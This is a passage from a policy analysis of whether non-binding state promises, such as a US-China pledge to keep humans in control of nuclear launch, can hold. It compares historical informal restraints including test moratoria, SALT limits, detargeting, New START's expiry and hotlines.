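| Tracking a rival's submarines and mobile missiles | A better chance of destroying them | Mainly the rival | Cheating pays 5 |

The Lima sentence covers the top row of the table, where states have their own reasons to keep their promises. Extending it to the lower rows would begin to bring in promises that states might want to break.

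A use of AI can also move between the two versions as the technology improves. The Russian missile commander Karakaev allowed for this when he called replacing the human "currently impractical". If automated systems became reliable enough to raise the payoff from secret cheating to 4, the same promise, with its wording unchanged, would need a detection chance of about one in 18 per round.

### Do states keep these promises because they ask so little?

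States comply with most of their international agreements, and some scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that states choose which agreements to make. They compare such states to school orchestras that lose three-quarters of their rehearsals but still make about as few mistakes as orchestras in a district without cuts, perhaps because they switched to easier music.

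They measure an agreement's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, with a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. These figures come from assumed payoffs, but the pattern is the same as in the game above.

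By that measure the Lima sentence has almost no depth. Human control was already American policy, and there is no sign that China had to change anything. Perfect compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the two countries could keep a promise about warning or targeting, where the temptation to break it is greater.

Some arms treaties seem to conflict with the theory. Downs and colleagues accept that the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms reductions required large cuts, apparently without strong enforcement provisions. They argue that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the earlier arms build-up is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any deep agreement that survives without enforcement can be called shallower than it looks.

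In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes defend the opposing view that states often break agreements without deciding to, for example because the terms are unclear, the government lacks the capacity to comply or circumstances change. Their argument fits AI in nuclear command better than Downs and colleagues' examples might suggest. A contractor could add a language model to a planning tool, and officers could come to rely on it, without any leader choosing to give up human control. Punishment would do little about this kind of drift, but a question from the other state or a domestic audit might help.

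The two explanations call for different remedies, and both kinds of breach are possible. A government that deploys a secret tracking system does so knowingly, but it may not realize that its officers have gradually stopped questioning a fused estimate.

### Why some lines are easier to hold

A promise that no court can enforce works best if both sides can tell where its limits are. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied bargaining between rivals who can barely communicate. They can still coordinate if one solution, which he called a focal point, stands out so clearly that each expects the other to expect it.

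In a passage that appears to be Schelling's, reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, the rule "no gas" is easier to settle on in war than gas only against soldiers or only after a warning. The same goes for nuclear weapons, because if ten are allowed, a state can argue for eleven. A complete ban stands out, while a state can challenge any partial limit by proposing a slightly different one.

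The rule that humans decide on nuclear use stands out in the same way. Strategic warning, where software has sorted signals for decades, has no comparable line. A rule that a program may remove clutter but not conflicting evidence would be sensible, but two governments would have to negotiate it in detail because they would not arrive at it independently. This may partly explain why the Lima understanding does not cover warning.

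The comparison with gas is limited, however, because an automated step inside a command centre is hard for other states to detect. Soldiers notice a gas attack, and the whole world would notice a nuclear explosion, but automation leaves no such trace. Two states could agree exactly which steps not to automate and still not know whether the other was complying.

An unspoken agreement can also be hard to tell from ordinary caution. The economist Robert Sugden suggested to the American Economic Association that the United States may have stayed out of Hungary during the Soviet invasion of 1956 because of a tacit understanding about spheres of influence. In Lipson's view, the United States had enough reason to hold back in Eastern Europe without expecting anything in return, because intervention was dangerous and unlikely to succeed.

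He proposes telling a bargain from a mere pattern by how one side reacts when the other changes its behaviour. It will complain of betrayal if there was a bargain, but will only be surprised if there was a pattern. Human control before Lima was probably a pattern, since each government kept people in charge for its own safety. The Lima sentence gives each government a basis for complaint if the other stops keeping people in charge.

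### Cheap talk and false reassurance

Any government can say that humans will control its nuclear weapons, including one that is building an automatic launcher. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. The objection that these promises are cheap talk is largely right in the game where cheating has a payoff of 5. Honest and dishonest governments both benefit if the other side believes them, so both will make the promise, and the other side can't use it to tell them apart.

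In Verdier's model in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, informal arrangements neither enforce themselves nor convey information. They can still last in mild forms of the prisoner's dilemma if the parties have alternatives to the arrangement. Non-binding promises may therefore last where the temptation to cheat is small, but are unlikely to where it is large.

Talk is more useful in the assurance game. A state that planned to cheat would still want its rival to hold back, because it would then get 2 instead of 1, so its promise to hold back does not prove that it is sincere. But if the promise convinces the rival to hold back, the speaker's own best choice is to keep it. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, likewise find that where states mainly need to coordinate, a focal point is enough to produce compliance.

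A public promise may also influence decisions inside the state that made it. An officer who objects to a new automated system can cite the president's promise. This is plausible, and in a secretive bureaucracy it could matter more than foreign opinion, but outsiders would rarely see it happen.

A more damaging objection is that an empty promise can be worse than none. Lipson gives the example of the Basic Principles Agreement, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972 to clarify the rules of their rivalry. It was vague, and it gave the false impression that the United States accepted the Soviet position on competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". The two accounts of Shenzhen create a similar risk if Washington is relying on a rule that Beijing never accepted.

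The harm from misplaced trust depends on what a government gives up because of it. In the game, the deceived state gets 0 because it held back while its rival cheated. Under the Lima sentence, neither side has to dismantle a weapon or stop spying on the other's command system, so misplaced trust would do little direct harm. Lipson adds that informal agreements raise expectations less than treaties do and are therefore less likely to deceive the naive.

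The indirect harm may be greater, because leaders who think the subject was settled in Lima have less reason to discuss warning. This could be why the government talks of 2026 have produced no public commitment on AI in nuclear warning, but mistrust and the choice of economic officials to lead the talks could explain it equally well.

A promise can also be useful to a government that doubts its rival will keep it. War on the Rocks suggests that once two rivals share expectations about behaviour, a departure from them can serve as early warning. If China or the United States stopped repeating the Lima sentence, or began to qualify it, the other would have reason to look more closely.

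### What a treaty would add and cost

A treaty would increase the political damage from cheating but would not by itself make cheating easier to detect. If a treaty doubled the loss after detection in the original game, the detection chance needed for restraint would halve, from one in nine to one in 18. If detection were impossible, no penalty would help. Inspections could make cheating detectable, but states can sign a treaty without them or allow them under a non-binding arrangement.

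| | Treaty | Non-binding understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Time to conclude | Often years, plus ratification | Days to months |
| Cost of a breach | Higher, because the promise is formal and public | Lower, and easier to deny |
| Definitions | Negotiators usually have to settle them | Can stay open |
| Changing the terms | Amendment, often with new ratification | A new statement |
| Leaving | Usually formal notice | Silence may be enough |
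| New government | The obligation continues | Depends on whether the successor accepts it |

Ratification is a serious obstacle in the United States, where two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. Negotiations can also take years. According to figures Lipson cites, the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 took eight years to complete and the SALT II treaty on strategic arms took seven, and the Senate never approved SALT II. An AI treaty negotiated at that pace could define its subject in terms of software that was no longer in use.

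Lipson explains why arms control is nevertheless usually done by treaty. Missiles take years to build, satellites can detect many of them, and negotiators can limit a treaty to known weapons for a fixed period. Each side can then predict fairly well what it will give up by complying. AI software changes quickly and is hard to observe, so his reasoning favours an informal agreement for most of its military uses. War on the Rocks reaches a similar conclusion and adds that great powers have had little interest in new arms control since New START expired. They are also reluctant to limit a technology whose military value they cannot yet judge.

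Treaties and non-binding pledges differ less on withdrawal than it seems, because states can leave treaties too, often under clauses that set out how. According to Lipson, such clauses reduce the damage to a state's reputation from leaving, which makes governments more willing to join. A notice period has one clear advantage over a pledge that can simply lapse, because the other side learns that the promise is ending.

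Guzman finds it puzzling that states choose soft law, meaning commitments without full legal force, and often leave out monitoring as well, even though this makes their promises less credible. In a later article, Guzman and Meyer suggest that states do this to avoid losses. Tougher penalties deter more violations, but some violations happen anyway, and punishing them usually leaves both sides worse off. States may prefer a softer agreement if they expect those losses to outweigh the benefit of extra deterrence.

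That explanation fits nuclear command well. If China automated part of its launch system, the United States would make itself less safe by automating its own in return. It could retaliate in other ways, such as by ending the AI dialogue or tightening export controls, but these would also have drawbacks for the United States.

A treaty would add little to the self-interest that already deters states from breaking a bare promise of human control over launch. Its main benefit would be durability. A treaty in force would have bound the United States under Trump until it formally withdrew, whereas the status of the Lima sentence is unclear.

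## How long have past informal restraints lasted?

Informal restraints between nuclear-armed states have lasted from less than three years to more than thirty. But duration alone is a poor measure of success. One of the longest-lasting promises, not to aim missiles at each other in peacetime, may have lasted only because nobody could verify whether the other side was keeping it.

Some of these restraints began as parallel announcements, and others as treaties that expired or never took effect. In each case, states limited themselves for some years without a treaty in force that required it, or after the treaty's inspections had stopped.

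### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year once talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. Britain joined him, and the Soviet Union stopped after two final tests in early November. Each government announced its own halt on condition that the others also stopped, and they signed no agreement.

A violation in the atmosphere would have been easy to notice, because the explosion would have left radioactive debris that aircraft could collect thousands of kilometres away. Small underground explosions were harder to identify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes, and arguments over how to detect them held up the Geneva talks.

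The promise not to test nuclear weapons had weakened before it was broken. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, although he said it would give notice first. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Over the next two months it carried out dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

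The nuclear testing moratorium lasted two years and ten months. Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume, and they prepared while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. Foreign sensors could detect only explosions, not a decision to prepare for one. An automated launch system poses a similar problem, since a state could build and test it while keeping its promise not to switch it on.

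The three governments had not agreed on what counted as a test either. During the moratorium, the Los Alamos laboratory carried out experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of high explosive. The Eisenhower administration decided that these did not break its promise and kept them secret.

### Testing since the 1990s

The current restraint on nuclear testing also began with separate announcements. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium in October 1991. The US Congress imposed one in 1992, and President Bill Clinton extended it the following year. France stopped testing in 1992, resumed for six tests in 1995 and 1996, and then stopped for good. China carried out its last acknowledged test in July 1996.

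That September, states began to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban all nuclear explosions but has never come into force. The United States signed but never ratified it, China is waiting for the United States to ratify first, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The restraint is partly legal, because a state that has signed a treaty has some duty not to defeat its purpose. But a moratorium is still the main restraint on testing by the largest nuclear powers.

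India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and then declared their own moratoria. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and no state has openly tested since.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an international network of about 300 sensor stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. Baker found no known major failure in the network's record. It can miss very small explosions, since the head of the organisation that runs it says it can observe only those equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

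The moratorium came under its greatest strain in October 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. Later remarks by the vice-president and the defense secretary did not settle the question.

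In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the United States was ready to match the low-yield nuclear tests it accuses China and Russia of conducting in secret. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports Yeaw's evidence against China. Instruments in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event on 22 June 2020. Yeaw said it was almost certainly an explosion, probably muffled by a large underground cavity.

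China called the accusation "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese test site. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* likewise calls the seismic data inconclusive and recommends that nuclear-armed states discuss voluntary confidence-building measures for their former test sites.

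Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators in March that the government had made "no decision" on a testing programme, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground nuclear explosions, which the United States last carried out in 1992. By October, American scientists had blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). No American nuclear explosion has been publicly reported since Trump's order.

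If the American accusations are wrong, the restraint has held for about thirty years among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Even false accusations could end it, because a state that believes its rival is cheating below the detection threshold has a reason to cheat too, or to withdraw openly. A rule about AI in nuclear warning would face this problem with violations of any size, because outside sensors would not reliably detect even large ones.

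### Observing SALT I and SALT II without a treaty in force

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. It expired in October 1977, before the two sides had finished its successor. Each government stated separately that it did not intend to do anything inconsistent with the old limits while the talks continued, provided the other showed similar restraint.

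Presidents Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the successor, SALT II, in June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never came into force. Ronald Reagan had called it fatally flawed, but as president he said in 1982 that the United States would not undercut the existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

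The two sides could check most of this by themselves. Baker notes that under some arms treaties they relied on satellites, and presumably spies, without inspections. Both SALT agreements forbade interference with the other side's satellites.

Both sides gave up weapons to stay within the limits. The Soviet Union scrapped old missile submarines to make room for new ones. In 1985 a new Trident submarine was about to put the United States over the SALT II limit on missiles with several warheads, so Reagan ordered an older submarine dismantled. By the measure Downs and colleagues call depth, these limits were more demanding than the Lima sentence.

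The United States and the Soviet Union informally observed the SALT II limits that kept their forces roughly where they were, but the treaty's reductions lapsed when it was not ratified. The Soviet Union had 2,504 long-range missiles and bombers when it signed and never made the cuts to 2,250 that the treaty would have required.

By 1984 Washington was accusing Moscow of violating SALT II, which allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. The Americans said the Soviet SS-25 was a second new type, while Moscow called it a modernised version of an older missile. The treaty contained detailed rules on how far a modernised missile could differ from the original, but the two governments still disagreed about whether the SS-25 met them. A dispute over whether an officer still exercises "human control" would have no such rules to refer to.

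The United States observed the SALT I limits for nine years after they expired and the SALT II limits for more than seven years after signing the treaty. Reagan announced in May 1986 that the SALT limits would no longer determine American forces, and the United States exceeded them that November by equipping one more B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being.

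### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992

The largest informal reduction in nuclear weapons took a few days to arrange. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from abroad and destroy them. Its surface ships and attack submarines would no longer carry tactical nuclear weapons in normal circumstances, and its bombers would come off alert.

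Bush asked Gorbachev to reciprocate, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar steps. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended these steps in January 1992. He promised to destroy half of the tactical warheads for aircraft and for air-defence missiles, and a third of those for ships. These announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

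Speed was one of the main reasons for avoiding a treaty, which would have taken years. Bush wanted Soviet tactical weapons back under central control before the country fell apart. Without a treaty, the two sides did not have to agree on definitions or inspections. They also did not have to cut the same number of weapons, which suited Moscow because its stockpile was much larger and its size was uncertain.

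Bush's order covered about 2,100 American artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. By one widely repeated estimate, the two countries together took up to 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, but the figure is uncertain because Moscow never published its starting total. The United States finished dismantling its nuclear artillery shells in 2003 and now has around 200 tactical nuclear weapons.

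Other states could observe only some of the results. They might notice that weapons had left a foreign base or that a ship no longer carried them, but not that a Russian factory had dismantled a warhead. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not fully carried out its promises on ground-based weapons. Russia answered that it had practically done so and that the cuts had been a gesture of goodwill, not an obligation. Under a formal treaty, Russia could still have disputed the facts but would have had trouble denying that it had an obligation.

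The dispute continues. *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году* (Topwar.ru, 2026), a Russian-language summary of Federation of American Scientists estimates, says Russia has about 1,794 warheads for tactical and other shorter-range weapons. US intelligence estimates 1,000 to 2,000, a range that shows how little outsiders know after 35 years. Russia had moved all its tactical warheads out of Belarus by 1992. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a nuclear storage site there now appears to be nearly finished.

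Even if Russia kept only most of its promises, the initiatives removed more nuclear weapons than many treaties have. Much of that reduction will last even if leaders change their minds, because a state that has dismantled a warhead needs time and a factory to replace it. The order on bombers is easier to reverse. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers from stores at their bases within days or weeks.

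### The detargeting pledges of 1994 and 1998

Detargeting is the closest precedent for a promise about AI in nuclear command because both concern the contents of military computers, which satellites cannot see and a crew can change in minutes.

In Moscow on 14 January 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by 30 May neither country would aim its strategic nuclear missiles at the other in day-to-day operations. They said the two countries would no longer run their nuclear forces as though they were enemies. Britain and China each made a similar arrangement with Russia that year. Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, agreed on detargeting in Beijing on 27 June 1998. China had long wanted a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States would not give one, and detargeting was easier to accept.

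A ballistic missile's guidance computer steers it during the first minutes of flight and must be given target data before launch. To detarget a missile, its crew removes the data for a target in the other country or replaces it with something harmless. Some American missiles could stand ready without a target, but the guidance system of the land-based Minuteman III needed one, so the US Air Force targeted it at points in the open ocean.

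Both countries kept their wartime targets in their command systems, ready to load, and neither had to alter its war plans, warheads or crew readiness. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied both command systems, estimated that Russia could re-aim its silo-based missiles in about ten seconds. American crews could also restore their targets quickly, so retargeting would barely delay a launch.

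The main practical benefit was protection against an accident. If an American missile with an ocean target launched accidentally, it would fall into the sea. But Blair argued that a Russian missile launched without authorisation would automatically revert to its main wartime target. If he was right, detargeting made an American accident less dangerous to Russia but did much less to protect the United States.

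Detargeting did not prevent a mistaken decision to launch. In January 1995, less than eight months after the deadline, Russian radar operators identified a Norwegian research rocket as a possible missile, and the alert reached Yeltsin. If he had ordered a launch, the normal procedure would have supplied the targets. The Lima sentence has a similar gap because it does not cover warning.

Neither side could check the other's compliance. An American officer visiting a Russian launch centre could have read the display on a console, but a crew could have changed the setting as soon as he left. Satellites could not detect the change because a missile looks the same whatever target its computer holds. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that Russia or China kept the promise, though nobody has shown that either broke it.

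After the detargeting pledge, Clinton repeatedly told American audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children. This was true, at best, of the missiles' everyday settings, and it could leave the impression that a Russian attack had become physically harder. Lipson criticized the Basic Principles Agreement of 1972 for creating a false impression of agreement, and a milder version of that criticism applies here. The pledge may have reduced public pressure to take missiles off alert, although it did not mislead military planners, who knew how quickly they could reverse it.

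No government has formally withdrawn from the detargeting pledges. Barack Obama and the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, repeated the pledge between their countries in 2009, and the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2010 said that American missiles still had ocean targets. In 2007 and 2008, Vladimir Putin threatened to aim missiles at European countries that hosted American missile defences. This did not break Russia's promise to the United States, because the threats concerned other countries, but he treated targeting as something Russia could change at will.

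The 1994 detargeting pledge has lasted 32 years on paper, though its age is little evidence of compliance. The 1958 test moratorium ended on a known day because other countries could detect the explosion that broke it. But if Russia had returned its missiles to their wartime targets in 1999 or 2014, the pledge would still appear intact.

Clinton and Yeltsin's detargeting pledge was better than Biden and Xi's Lima understanding in two respects. It called for crews to do something specific by a fixed date, so any officer could tell whether an American or Russian missile complied, while the Lima understanding contains no such instruction. The pledge also covered the whole strategic missile force, whereas the Lima understanding left out warning systems.

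The Lima promise may be harder to reverse than detargeting, but only while neither country has a launch system that it could make automatic by changing the settings.

### New START before and after its expiry

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons. It came into force in February 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, and the two governments exchanged data and notifications.

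New START's checks ended before its limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty remained formally in force for the next three years, but each side relied on the other's word and on its own intelligence.

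The limits held fairly well during those years. The US government reported that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times in 2024, but it had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The Federation of American Scientists says the finding of a possible small excess came from national technical means, such as satellites, rather than from inspectors, so a government can learn a lot about missiles without on-site visits.

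In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

The governments gave differing accounts of what would follow. On 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, Russia's foreign ministry said both sides were free of "any obligations or symmetrical declarations" connected with it, according to WSOC-TV's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months. On 5 February, Trump wrote that he wanted a new treaty rather than an extension. The next day, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that the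 Abu Dhabi talks had covered arms control but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere".

Less than a week after the expiry, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. He called this a moratorium and said there was reason to believe that the United States was in no hurry to abandon the limits either. The United States made no matching promise. DiNanno pointed out that it could deploy warheads it held in reserve if the president decided to.

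The SALT I limits had more support when they outlasted their expiry in 1977, because both governments declared that they intended to keep observing them. Since New START expired in February 2026, Russia has made a conditional promise to observe its limits, while the United States has apparently stayed within them for its own reasons. Lipson would call the American restraint a pattern of behavior rather than a bargain, so Moscow would have little basis for complaint if it ended.

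It is hard to say whether the two sides have stayed within the limits. Estimates in Topwar.ru put about 892 Russian warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines in March 2026. The total of 1,596 is 46 more than New START allowed, without counting bombers. That excess is small for an estimate made without Russian data, and it may come from different counting rules. But when a limit is unverified and one side is close to it, even a small apparent excess can raise suspicion.

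Neither Russia nor the United States could greatly enlarge its deployed forces quickly. Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, but adding warheads to all its submarines would take months and changing its land-based missiles could take years, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists describes similar obstacles for the United States. Submarines would have to return to port in turn, and work on land-based missiles would compete for people and money with a modernisation programme that is already late. These delays give each side time to notice a breach and respond, and they may explain much of the restraint since February, whatever the value of Lavrov's promise.

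In October the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia had no bilateral dialogue with the United States on strategic stability, only occasional meetings at international events, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Putin had said on 1 October that he was ready to return to negotiations, but Moscow had received no answer to its proposals. On 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization expressed regret that Putin's idea of preserving the status quo under New START had failed, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

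At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, leaders discussed nuclear arms control for the first time since the treaty expired, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China still wanted the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it would accept limits. The day after the summit, Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying that dialogue on nuclear arms control would resume, the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported.

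### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

The United States and China have also made an informal promise about hacking. In Washington on 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so whether stealing the design of a fighter aircraft broke it could depend on who used the design and why.

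Unlike with detargeting, outsiders could partly check whether this promise was kept, because victims and security companies can detect intrusions. The American company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China. It saw around 60 intrusions by them a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten a month by the spring of 2016.

The pledge cannot explain the whole decline, which began in 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. Xi was also fighting corruption in the armed forces and reorganising them, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit and brought their other hacking under tighter control. On this view, the pledge confirmed a change that Xi already wanted for his own reasons.

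The hackers may also have become harder to catch. Some work seems to have moved from the military to China's civilian intelligence service, whose teams were more skilful. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, mostly in its customers' networks, so a drop in its figures could reflect better hiding as well as less hacking. Most likely, these causes combined, and the threat of sanctions gave Xi a reason to make the promise when he did.

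The improvement that followed the 2015 US-China pledge against hacking to steal commercial secrets lasted perhaps two years, and the pledge may not have caused it. By late 2018 a senior US National Security Agency official had said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, and American prosecutors were charging hackers linked to Chinese intelligence with stealing commercial secrets. China denied the accusations. Relations had by then deteriorated into a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose by ignoring the pledge.

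### The cases compared

| Restraint | Form | What outsiders could see | How long it held | What ended or strained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Parallel announcements | Most explosions, but not preparations | 2 years 10 months | Berlin crisis; Soviet decision to resume |
| SALT I limits after 1977 | Parallel statements on an expired agreement | Silos and submarines, by satellite | About 9 years | Reagan dropped the SALT limits in 1986 |
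| SALT II limits | Signed treaty that never came into force | Launchers, by satellite | More than 7 years, without the cuts | Accusations of cheating; US decision to exceed the limits |
| Cuts in tactical weapons, 1991–1992 | Parallel announcements | Some withdrawals, little of the destruction | 35 years, in part | Doubts about Russian compliance; storage site in Belarus |
| No nuclear tests since the 1990s | Moratoria, plus a treaty not in force | All but very small explosions | About 30 years among the five recognised powers | Alleged secret tests; Trump's order of 2025 |
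| Detargeting, 1994 and 1998 | Joint statements by presidents | Nothing | 32 and 28 years on paper | No formal end; actual compliance unknown |
| No commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Joint commitment by presidents | Intrusions that victims discovered | About 2 years, if it had any effect | Trade war; renewed hacking, according to the US |
| New START limits without inspections or data, 2023–2026 | Treaty in force, suspended by Russia | Missiles, submarines and bombers, by satellite | 3 years | Possible small excess in 2024; expiry |
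| New START limits since February 2026 | Conditional Russian promise, no American one | The same | 10 months so far, apparently | No talks; no data exchange |

Three restraints in this table have lasted more than twenty years, at least in part: the cuts in tactical weapons, the later test moratoria and detargeting. Four ended sooner, and the two New START cases are too recent or too closely tied to a treaty to count. If the other seven were a random sample of informal restraints, the 95% confidence interval for the share that last more than twenty years would be 10% to 82%. That range is too wide to help predict how long the Lima understanding will last.

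The sample is also skewed, because it consists of famous cases and governments publicise promises more readily than quiet restraint. An unspoken understanding might be missing from the history books whether it held for decades or collapsed within a week. All the cases involve the United States, and three of the long-lived ones date from the few years around the end of the Cold War, when Moscow was weak and both sides expected to become partners. Those three may have lasted more because of the conditions of that period than because of their form.

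Reagan gave up a submarine to stay within SALT II's limits, which shows that states sometimes make real sacrifices without a treaty in force. The initiatives of 1991 show that large cuts don't always need years of negotiation. Detargeting, the case most like a promise about AI, shows only that presidents will make an uncheckable promise about military software and leave it in place for decades. There is no public evidence on whether the software did what they promised.

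## Did hotlines and notification arrangements work when they were needed?

The American-Russian arrangements have a mixed but fairly good record, while the American-Chinese ones have repeatedly failed in crises. All of them carry information or set rules for encounters, and none limits forces. Several are binding under international law, though people often call them informal. Their successes are therefore weaker evidence for non-binding promises than they seem.

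### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that the United States proposed a direct link that December and that it began operating on 30 August 1963. The two sides chose a teletype, which printed messages, over a telephone because they feared that conversation could lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations.

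The 1963 agreement that set up the U.S.-Soviet hotline is binding, even though it is titled a "memorandum of understanding", a name governments often use for non-binding documents. The U.S. State Department's *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding* (1963) is part of the official American treaty series and gives 20 June 1963 as the date the agreement entered into force. The agreement requires the two governments to maintain the line, but it doesn't require either leader to use it or to tell the truth over it.

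US and Soviet leaders first used the Moscow-Washington hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Simon and Simon (2017) studied the messages in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. Neither side used the line from 12 May to 4 June, when it might have helped prevent the war. Once the fighting began, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days.

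The hotline helped most when the leaders used it to share facts. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, and Johnson told Kosygin about it at once. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Johnson also used the line to deny the accusation that American aircraft were fighting alongside Israel's, reminding Kosygin that the Soviets knew where the American carriers were. Moscow asked its own ships, which confirmed that the accusation was false, and it disappeared from the Soviet media.

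The hotline could also carry threats. On 10 June, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take military action if Israel did not stop fighting. According to Miller, Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. But he made no threats in his written replies, and he told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. The two men exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the war ended that day. The messages probably helped, but Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

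Simon and Simon point out a drawback of this speed. That same day, a KGB officer met an American official for lunch to find out how Washington would respond to a Soviet intervention, but the leaders had already dealt with the matter over the hotline. If their exchange had gone badly, Moscow would have had to decide without the officer's information.

War on the Rocks reports that the United States used the hotline again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. The most alarming message of that war, however, came through the Soviet ambassador in Washington. On the night of 24 October, he passed on a letter from Leonid Brezhnev warning that Moscow might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide before it replied. The hotline did not stop either side from communicating through military moves.

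### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships deliberately bumped each other, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes by the American carrier *Essex*, killing its whole crew.

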